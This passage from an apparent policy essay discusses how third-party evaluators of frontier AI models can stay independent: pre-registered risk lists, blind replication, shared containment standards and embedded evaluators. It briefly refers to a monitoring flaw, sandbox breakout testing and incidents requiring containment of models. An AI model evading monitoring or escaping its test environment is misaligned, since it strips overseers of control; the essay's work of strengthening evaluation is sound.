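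Forensic science offers a precedent in a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners record what they see in a fingerprint or DNA sample from a crime scene before they look at the suspect's, because knowing what to expect can change what they notice. The comparison is imperfect, since an examiner has a particular sample to describe, while testers have to imagine dangers with little information to guide them. Testers who have worked at the developer or read its published risk report also can't forget what they learned.

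Writing the list first would cost little money but take some time. If it took one day of a five-day test, the tester would have only four days left to work with the model. Testers could avoid most of this delay by keeping a general list up to date between tests and adapting it to each model in an hour or two. They would still get the developer's information about known weaknesses, but slightly later.

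### Blind replication

Repeating a test can reveal mistakes in how someone ran it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. It notes that replication often reveals coding errors, sensitivity to small changes in a prompt, and biased scoring. But its method calls for the original prompts and scoring rules, so a second team that uses them will repeat any flaws in them.

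A stricter version would give the second team only the question, such as whether a model can help a novice get into a hospital's network. The team would design its own test and record its answer before seeing anyone else's. This would reduce the influence of shared tools and assumptions as well as simple mistakes. The approach conflicts with advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to compare early results with the developer's, though a team could do this after recording its own answer.

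Results from two different tests are harder to compare. If each team writes 50 equally difficult tasks for a model that can do 60% of such tasks, their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more about 36% of the time by chance. The teams would need several hundred tasks each, or they would have to settle for broad answers such as "probably can" and "probably can't". Two teams of former colleagues might also design similar tests without speaking to each other, much as the students in the Knight–Leveson experiment made the same geometry mistakes.

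Replication is expensive, and few testers want to use their limited time with a new model on a question someone else has already answered. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore reserve part of the common fund for replication. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original testers could veto the work, and a panel of testers who took no part in the original evaluation could examine disputed findings. This seems a sensible use of the money, especially for reassuring results near a threshold, where a shared mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

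### Rules that make testers more alike

Other proposals would make testing more uniform, often for good reasons. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing company Humane Intelligence, criticised companies for writing their own tests and grading themselves, which she argued can limit standardisation as well as bias the results. Chowdhury has also co-written a warning about a "monoculture" among evaluators. The two concerns are compatible, because testers can report their results in the same format and still look for different faults.

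Common rules make the most sense for containment (keeping a model inside its test environment). Other developers could adopt a list of practices like the one Anthropic drew up for its testers after the incidents of summer 2026.

A good containment standard would specify the result and let testers choose the software. If the rule is that a model must not reach any outside computer without permission, testers can meet it in different ways and have another team try to break out. Regulators may prefer to make everyone use one approved configuration because it would be easier to inspect, but an error in it could open every sandbox at once, so they should have several unrelated teams examine it.

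Shared tests of what models can do need more room for exceptions. Brundage and colleagues want a standard auditing process but stress that auditors also need freedom to explore with little structure, because this finds problems that planned tests miss. A tester could spend four days of a five-day test on shared tasks and the last day on its own ideas. This would preserve most of the comparison between models and give the tester a chance to find faults that the shared tasks don't cover.

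### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessments give outside testers roughly the same access as an employee, usually at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend making them continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and to control what the reports say, apart from narrow redactions.

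Two early assessments suggest that being on site helps. At Anthropic, METR found the monitoring flaw described above. At OpenAI, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on the Hugging Face incident but stayed for six, which let them ask how the company had put its data together and request more complete transcripts. But they couldn't question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

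Embedded evaluators also hear the developer's account of its own risks every day. They may attend its meetings, use its laptops and read its internal messages, conditions that favor the "cultural capture" James Kwak described in banking. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that long proximity could threaten independence, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review the findings. This would work best if the reviewers could see raw logs and choose some of the questions. Reviewers who saw only the finished report could check its reasoning but would have trouble noticing what the embedded team hadn't examined.

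Kalkar and colleagues object more fundamentally that embedding accustoms everyone to evaluation on the company's terms. In September 2026, Anthropic also partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. The consultants may bring habits that differ from those of METR's researchers, but they could lose those habits if they learn the job mainly from Anthropic.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer. They wouldn't depend on a developer for their pay, and a law could give them a right of access that METR lacks. These changes would strengthen the kinds of independence that most standards already cover. The evaluators' independence of judgement would depend largely on where the government found them, since the people best qualified to start quickly are former lab staff and their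 close collaborators.

A single agency with evaluators in every company could notice that one developer records a type of incident that another never mentions. But if all its evaluators followed the same manual, a danger missing from the manual could go unexamined at every company. The agency could reduce that risk by having its evaluators spend a few weeks each year at a different company, and by including people from outside AI on those visits. Developers would probably resist the visits because visitors might carry secrets between rivals, so the agency would need strict limits on what visitors could take with them.
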